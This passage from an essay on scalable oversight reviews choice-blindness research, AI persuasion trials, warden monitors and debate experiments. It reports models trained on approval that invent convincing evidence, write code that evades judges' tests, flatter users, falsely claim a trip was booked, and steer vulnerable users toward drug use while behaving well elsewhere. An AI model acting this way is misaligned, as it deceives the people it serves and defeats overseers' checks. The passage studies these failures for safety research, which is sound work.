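The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, including two of the reversed ones. Participants noticed about 47% of the reversals, counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Most participants (69%) missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. People were more likely to notice a reversal when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed 31% of reversals when their original rating was at either end of the scale. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

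Hall and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that these people had no real moral views, because that would mean half of Sweden had no views on the most prominent moral issues of the day.

Another possibility is that people notice the change and keep quiet. In the first choice-blindness experiment, in 2005, people picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They reported only 13% of the swaps. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. The 41 participants guessed which of two photographs had scored higher in a beauty contest. On eight occasions, they then saw the rejected photograph for five seconds before explaining their choice.

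Participants reported 56% of the swaps immediately. After the researchers revealed the trick and asked which pairs had been swapped, the total rose to 92%. Participants' pupils also widened on swaps they didn't mention at the time. Ten participants never objected during the experiment but later identified an average of nearly seven of their eight swaps. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for choices they hadn't made.

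This is good evidence that choice-blindness experiments overstate how little people know about their own choices. It doesn't establish the rate of blindness in other settings, because eight swaps and long viewing times probably made the trick easier to notice. Some participants could also have identified the wrong pictures afterwards by remembering what they had picked. But people who notice an error and politely explain it away are not much more useful as overseers than people who miss it.

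People who rate AI answers behave similarly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of AI answers, as raters do in RLHF. After four of these comparisons, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's title "morning star" by his association with Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its specific and accurate information.

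Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant said that the answer on the page was not the one they had picked. Some participants probably noticed more than they said, since nine who never objected described the trick in a later questionnaire. Many of the choices may also have been close. Participants agreed with the original raters of the same pairs only 56% of the time, and chance would have given about 50%.

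The swaps also came after participants had made their choices, so they would not have put wrong labels into a training set. The experiment shows that raters often fail to correct an altered record of their own judgement. It gives little reason to think that Alice's wish to stay healthy is as unstable as a preference between two paragraphs about Lucifer.

The evidence is less clear on whether a swapped answer changes what people want afterwards. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that people can come to like an option more within seconds of seeing it presented as their choice. This fits research collected by Kanwal and Tran, in which choosing something changes preferences mostly when the original preference was weak. Hall's group has also reported shifting people's voting intentions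 by swapping their answers. But in an Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 56 people caught only 40% of 131 altered political answers. They could defend an opinion they had never given, but nobody who supported one of the two presidential candidates changed their voting intention.

### What one conversation with an AI can change

An AI can change someone's mind by arguing with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, spent about 14 minutes in a text chat with either a human or an AI, and then rated it again. A control group talked to an AI about something non-political.

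The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and earned bonuses for persuading people. Most later tried again after two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
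|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong.

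In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again. The AI's effect on their ratings had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The people in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

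An opinion about a policy is also only partly a preference, because it depends on what someone believes the policy would do. Someone who wants less poverty may turn against a benefit after reading that it doesn't work, without caring any less about the poor. The AI persuaded people mostly by offering information, so it may have changed many people's beliefs without changing their goals. Donating a small bonus is closer to acting on a preference, but one gift of a few pence doesn't show that a person has become more generous. It would be evidence of a lasting change if people later acted differently on their own initiative, in situations the AI had not discussed with them.

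Changing people's beliefs can be dangerous on its own. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI moved average belief substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more than those who heard the case against it. An overseer who relied on these ratings would have favoured the AI that misled people. A later correction reversed the effect, but somebody had to know that it was needed.

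### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People in such experiments agree to discuss a topic with an AI that tries to change their minds. An assistant in everyday use would have to wait for the topic to come up or raise it unprompted. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot to test this. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot before the eight-week experiment began. During the experiment, the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week on whatever subjects they liked.

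For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted in naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, some of these participants had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else talked about autumn.

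The researchers measured how many people would vote for a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support by 1 percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to rule out no effect. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure based on three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the open effect was about ten times as large, at 0.36.

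One reason for the difference is that many people never saw the argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of the covert group still never saw it. Among people who saw it because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations. The arguments were brief, at about 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open group. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings saw the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

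The comparison favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas the covert arguments could have come weeks before the final survey. Opinion changes faded quickly in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so much of the 21 points might also have disappeared within months. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, discussing social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably moved participants' views by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. Repeated conversations could in principle keep an opinion from drifting back, but the weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect was growing.

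The covert group was also slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. This gives people some protection against a company that quietly changes its chatbot's instructions, but it is less reassuring about an assistant whose influence people enjoy, such as one that soothes Alice about her diet.

These experiments don't establish a limit on what a stronger AI could do. The debating champions moved people only 3.6 points further than random online workers did, so skill may make a limited difference in a short text chat, and there must be some limit to how many claims a person can take in. But *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven leading models differed in how persuasive they were, so results for one system may not hold for another.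 A much more capable AI also wouldn't have to rely on short chats or occasional remarks. It could learn over several years what moves a particular person, and influence what they read, whom they meet and what they find easy to do. No experiment here gave an AI that much control over someone's life. In every experiment, the researchers also told the AI to persuade, so the results don't show how much influence training on approval would produce without that instruction.

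### An AI that warns people about another AI

A second AI might notice influence that people miss. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people, who each made four decisions with an AI's help: which candidate to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to pitch to a board, and which files to let a coding assistant access. In two of the four tasks, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a fund with high fees. For some participants, a second AI, called a "warden", read the conversation and sent them private warnings when it suspected manipulation. The warden could not block anything and was a weaker model than the one it monitored.

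Without the warden, 65.4% of decisions matched the manipulative AI's goal, including any that people would have made anyway. With the warden, this fell to 30.4%. The reduction was largest for investments, at 45 percentage points, and smallest for hiring, at 19 points, where it could have been due to chance. This is encouraging for scalable oversight, because the warden was less capable than the AI it was checking. But the difference in capability was small compared with the one alignment researchers worry about, and nobody had trained the stronger model to get past a warden.

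The warnings also made honest assistants 8.6 percentage points less likely to get people to the appropriate decision. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes wrongly treated a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. The warden was meant to protect people from influence, but in the investment task it influenced some of them itself by reinforcing their wish to avoid the worst outcome, although their stated goal was to maximise returns.

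In most of these tasks, the participant had a fixed goal, such as earning the highest return, and the manipulative AI tried to get them to act against it. A warden can check advice against a fixed goal. This would be harder if an assistant were gradually persuading Marta to give up the cello, because her goal itself would be changing.

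## Experiments that train models on human approval

A model trained on approval could learn to mislead or steer people if that earns better ratings, even if it is never told to persuade. Several groups have tested this by training models on approval and comparing how good their work looked with how good it was.

### Agreeing with the user

Much of the early evidence concerns *sycophancy*, in which a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, typically by agreeing with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked "Are you sure?"

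To find out whether human ratings encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness. They used GPT-4 to describe how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and calculated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6%.

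Sharma and colleagues also compared different replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a convincing reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the convincing false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and the researchers had selected the most convincing false reply from 4,096 attempts for each misconception. The experiment therefore shows how raters respond to very convincing arguments for false claims, but not how often they would see such arguments in ordinary training.

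It is less clear that optimising for these preferences makes a model more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the assistant became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes and gave biased feedback more often over the course of its reinforcement learning, but it was already sycophantic before that stage began.

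*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of models from five families at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, while every version with further training sometimes did. When the user named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training included imitating example answers as well as optimising for preferences, so training for approval may not be the only cause.

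Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise sycophancy research for not studying how people perceive sycophancy. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), an experiment with 1,000 participants, provides some of the missing evidence. People found assistants that shared their opinions more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Agreement therefore seems to win approval even where it doesn't indicate the quality of the advice.

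### Wrong answers that convinced the judges

A model can also win approval by making its mistakes harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained with RLHF by giving people three to ten minutes to judge whether an output was correct. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

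In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the text and three minutes to decide. Wen and colleagues ran this training twice, with different reward models. One imitated human judgements of such arguments, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

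In the programming task, the model wrote short programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test each one. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model for this task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because judges in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests per program.

| Task and source of reward | Increase in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
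|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The judges' false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions with the first reward model and by 18.3 points on programming.

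The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds on average, up from 540, so they had not become lazier. On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly and contradicted itself less. On the programming task, the trained model wrote more tangled code, so judges stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

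When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for true correctness instead, it became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward made the errors convincing, as the theory of partial observation predicts. The researchers also tried to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. A similar method had been almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but here it did little better than chance. One possible reason is that the model had no internal representation of its errors for the method to detect.

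### Errors in the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-ran the code for the reading task, intending to build on this work. In each run, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the model that Wen and colleagues had started from chose B for 88.5% of questions.

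The code had cut each text to its first few hundred words. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether those words contained enough information to answer the question, and for 86 to 88% of the questions it answered no. The reward model was given none of the text. The model being trained therefore usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model had no text to check its answers against, so the training could teach it little more than to sound right.

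Chandna and colleagues then corrected the version that used Chatbot Arena ratings. They gave both models the full text, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50% while the reward increased.

They also ran a version that cut the text again but kept the other changes. The model learned little beyond guessing, which shows how much the missing text mattered. But its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so either the newer model or the new prompts were enough to remove the original pattern. The original result may therefore not tell us much about other systems.

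The programming task had a milder form of the same problem. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The limit may have led the model to write dense code, which would partly explain why the judges found its programs hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not re-run this task, or the reading task with the other reward model, although that reward model had also never received the texts.

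They didn't repeat the tests with human judges either. Their corrected model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody knows how often people would accept those wrong answers. The model could be better overall but have remaining errors that are more convincing.

Wen and colleagues told them that the flawed reward models were part of the design, because real raters often have limited information. This is a reasonable defence of hiding the text from the reward model, since overseers could not check much of the evidence if the capability gap were wide. It is a less convincing reason for hiding the text from the model being trained. The worry is that capable AI will have more information than its overseers, but the model in this experiment often had too little to answer. The original paper mentioned neither restriction and described its training as standard.

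The result with real people still holds. After the models were trained against a reward that could not properly check their work, their errors convinced more judges, although nobody had asked for this. The experiment no longer supports the stronger claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and its numbers probably overstate the size of the problem. The programming result is more reliable than the reading results because its reward at least ran the programs. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They add that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions, most famously the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew.

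Fluri also co-wrote *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which argues that vague concepts and fragile datasets lead researchers to read too much into how models behave.

If raters approve bad work because they know too little, telling them more should help. *RLHS* tested a method that shows raters a simulation of what happens after they take the AI's advice, and only then asks for their rating. In three advice tasks and in experiments with people, this produced better outcomes than immediate ratings, and people remained satisfied. The method needs an accurate simulation, which is difficult when consequences unfold over many stages, and nobody can yet simulate the state of Alice's kidneys twenty years into her treatment.

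### Training on the reactions of simulated users

A chatbot usually knows little about paid raters, but it can learn a lot about its users, who may also rate its answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. These users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit, asked for help booking a trip, wanted advice about doing something risky, or asked about politics.

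The model, a small version of Llama 3, already had safety training and almost always behaved well at first. In each round, Williams and colleagues collected its conversations and trained it on the ratings. When bad behaviour could get high ratings from every simulated user, the model learned it within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, violence and theft. The booking assistant told users that their trip was booked, even though its booking tool always failed.

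Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of therapy users who rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their habits to 2%. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It told them apart by their background information, which implied that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent and the others independent. It still targeted the susceptible users when the background didn't mention gullibility.

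Such a model is difficult to catch. If 2% of users were susceptible, and the model misbehaved with all of them and nobody else, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain two bad cases on average, and none about 13% of the time. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Here, better prediction of each user made the harm more precisely targeted, whereas Sotala expected the ability to predict people to supply most of what alignment needs.

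When Williams and colleagues had the therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answers. But an overseer who read that reasoning to check whether the chatbot cared about people could easily have been reassured.

They tried two remedies:

- They mixed in ordinary safety examples, which in some runs made up as much as 75% of the training data. The therapy chatbot remained almost as harmful but did better on the standard tests, so the remedy mostly made the problem harder to see.
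- They had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the bad behaviour, but no version of the filter was clearly best. The booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings and learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The filter recognised most of the harmful therapy conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave badly from borderline ones that got through.

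Larger models of another family, Gemma 2, developed similar behaviour. Training over conversations of up to ten steps did not make the behaviour significantly worse than training over one or two, but Williams and colleagues found training over the longer conversations unstable. Their results therefore don't settle whether longer horizons encourage more influence, as some of the formal models imply they do.

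The simulated users are the weakest part of this evidence. They behaved as the researchers' prompts described, so the 2% is an assumption, not an estimate of how many real people would reward harmful advice. In the setting with risky choices, users who took the risk had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They argue that the results matter if even a few real users respond in such ways. It seems likely that some do, since plenty of people reward flattery. It is less certain that a model could identify those people from real data, where ratings are scarce and have many causes.

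*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) had simulated customers, voters and social media users choose between messages from two small models, then trained the models on the winning messages. Bad behaviour became more common in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The rates were mostly low. The largest relative increase, 188.6%, was in one model's false social media posts, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's false posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same training. When real people compared product descriptions from before and after training, they chose the later version in 520 of 925 cases. The gain in appeal therefore carried over modestly from simulated audiences to real people, at least for product descriptions.

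### Training on the reactions of real users

The closest test with real users comes from Meta, whose chatbot lets people add a heart emoji to its replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three chatbots, which differed only in how much weight their training gave to hearts. Each chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

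| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The chatbots trained on hearts said goodbye more often, and the one trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes did so repeatedly to users who had not finished talking. They also became more cheerful and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

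This is good evidence that approval and helpfulness can diverge in a real product, but the failure was mild and easy to spot. Han and colleagues could limit it by giving hearts less weight. The helpfulness scores also came from another reward model, so they too are predictions of what raters would approve. People gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand. If 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation and gave hearts at the same rate as everyone else, a million messages would contain about 20 hearts from them. A model might need far more data than that to learn to single out those users.

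### Misleading people and changing what they want

In nearly all the failures in these experiments, the AI misleads people about what they got, as in the formal model of the hidden installation errors. People's preferences stay the same in these cases, so the traveller who was told about a booking that didn't exist still wants to fly.

The booking assistant comes closer to induced preference change, because when it could not get users the trips they wanted, it talked them into wanting those trips less. But a language model played the traveller, whose wish to see New York came from a prompt and lasted for two turns of conversation. The experiment in which a chatbot made users more likely to take up smoking has the same limitation.

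Some experiments have found that real people's preferences shift as they use AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences even when it is not* (2026), participants talked to an AI every day for four weeks. Among those assigned to discuss personal topics, the share who would choose an AI for personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among those assigned to other topics, the share who would choose an AI barely changed, from 20.2% to 19.0%. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) reports a related effect, as described in its title.

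This is a change in what people want, and the comparison between groups links it to the conversations. The comparison doesn't show that training on approval would lead a model to seek such changes. The change may simply come from familiarity. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of 992 people who asked an AI for advice over five days, found that several changes in how they dealt with the AI came mainly from repeated use, not from the AI adapting to them.

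Other preferences seem to be stable over time. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people reread instructions they had written about 22 months earlier for how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that the instructions still represented their preferences. However, the choice-blindness experiments suggest that this figure may overstate their consistency.

To show that training on approval changes what people want, researchers would have to train a model on real users' reactions over many rounds, compare those users with a group using an unchanged model, and measure what both groups want some time after they stop using the models. Williams and colleagues decided against training on real people because it would be very costly and, in settings such as therapy, possibly unethical. Meta's test had real users, random assignment and a model trained on people's reactions, but Han and colleagues report how many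 hearts users gave, not whether what they wanted changed afterwards.

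## Experiments on judging systems more capable than the judge

Developers who train models on approval assume that good work is easier to recognise than to produce, which is often true. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check, and people who can't cook can still tell when a meal is good.

Recognising good work isn't always easier than producing it. Anyone can write a diet plan, but recognising one that will keep Alice's kidneys healthy for twenty years takes either a great deal of medical knowledge or a twenty-year wait. Training can also make bad work harder to recognise, as Wen and colleagues found with the tangled programs their model wrote. The assumption that recognising is easier has held best in mathematics.

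### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 19 months to finish it, and would probably understand very little of it.

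Nobody had to read the proof to check it, because Alpöge released it as a *formal proof*. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking. Alpöge's proof is in Lean, a language designed for this, and a checking program can test whether each step follows from earlier ones without using any explanation of why the step is there.

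The next day, the communities around Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their reasons. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people ran the code through Lean without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

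In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own checks also found no errors. He is also writing a guide to the proof for human readers. Two days after the release, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. Mathematicians therefore knew the proof was correct before they had a full account of why it works.

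People still have to make sure that the computer is checking the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean, as a claim about natural numbers, is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version. A mistake that made a statement too easy would be more dangerous, because an AI could prove it and people might take it for the real theorem.

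For some theorems, even reading the statement is a lot of work. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

Relying on a proof checker also requires trusting the checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that some people began to worry that year that an AI might exploit a bug in Lean instead of finding a proof, much as a chatbot might flatter a rater instead of answering well. Breitner had not seen an AI try this unless asked to. But he had just written a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the community used it to check Alpöge's files.

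### What makes a result checkable

It helped that mathematicians had agreed on the question long before Claude answered it. A fixed rule determines whether each step is valid, so checking a longer proof takes more time but not better judgement. The checkers also worked on an inert copy of the proof, so nothing in Alpöge's files could interfere with them.

Someone judging whether an AI has fulfilled their preferences usually has none of these advantages. Marta never wrote down everything she hoped to get from the cello, and probably couldn't have. No rule determines whether a month of practice has brought her closer to it. She is also the one checking, and she has been talking to the assistant every day.

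Many tasks lie in between, because a person can check parts of them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when such partial checks justify accepting a claim that the person could not have produced. In one example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements against fixed records of speakers and rooms.

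Suppose the schedule has 100 requirements and breaks ten of them. One random check has a 10% chance of finding a broken one, and 30 independent checks have about a 96% chance, however persuasive the AI is. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, 30 checks will find it about a quarter of the time. Extra checks also make it more likely that a good schedule is rejected. If the organiser wrongly fails one good entry in every hundred, a perfect schedule will pass 30 checks only about 74% of the time.

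These guarantees hold only for a claim that stays the same throughout the review and is definitely true or false. An overseer could use random checks to find out whether Alice's assistant has been ordering the doses her doctor prescribed, but not whether she is living the way she wants to, if that question has no definite answer.

Many methods of scalable oversight break a task into smaller pieces, but this doesn't always remove the need for judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some pieces will themselves be vague questions, such as how much weight a particular experiment deserves, and that experts are likely to disagree about them.

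### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way to help people judge answers they can't check alone. Two equally capable AIs argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, a person or another AI, picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Suppose Alice's doctor is the judge. If one AI says Alice's pills are safe, the other can point to the blood test that suggests otherwise, and the doctor only needs to check that test. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than the truth.

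*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) is a theoretical paper that measures how much of a debate a judge has to inspect to reach the correct decision. It concludes that a few human judgements can be enough, even for complex tasks. But this kind of theory simplifies the judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, models human judgement as a function that returns a single yes or no to each question. If an assistant changed how Marta would answer, it would change the function, and proofs about a fixed function don't cover that.

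Experiments often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both on nine sets of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

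Kenton and colleagues found less benefit from debate when they compared it with judges answering the questions on their own. Debate helped when the questions were about an article that only the debaters could read. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, debate had a small advantage or none. An AI that is much more capable than its overseers will probably know things they don't, but it will also reason in ways they can't follow, and debate did little to help with that second problem.

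Kenton and colleagues also let the AIs choose which answer to defend. A consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. In a debate, the judge was much better at rejecting a wrong choice than with a consultant. This gives debate an advantage for training, because a consultant that chose a wrong answer by mistake would earn full reward whenever it convinced the judge.

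### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates why debate helps in some cases and not in others. In its version of debate, a stronger model solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic, played by the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition has no critic. The judge always sees the whole problem and solution.

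The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A computer can check the answers to both, so the researchers knew when a judge was right. They scored the judges using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems each solved alone | Change in judge's score with a critic | Correct verdicts where the judge checked the work, without and with a critic |
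|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% and 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% and 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% and 53% |

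The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings, and in the other two the change was small enough to be due to chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the largest Qwen model fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, and Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure the safer estimate.

Two conditions held in all three successful pairings and in neither of the others. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, because otherwise it has nothing to add. The judge also has to test what the critic says instead of accepting it. With a critic, gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped working through the problem and summarised the critic's opinion.

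Debate sometimes failed even though correct solutions were easier to recognise than to produce. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at finding them, with solve rates of 60 to 74% and checking rates of 76 to 91%. Debate failed in two of these pairings, where the judge alone could already tell correct solutions from incorrect ones about as well as the critic could.

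In the successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is more useful for training than rejecting fewer correct ones, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce them. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict.

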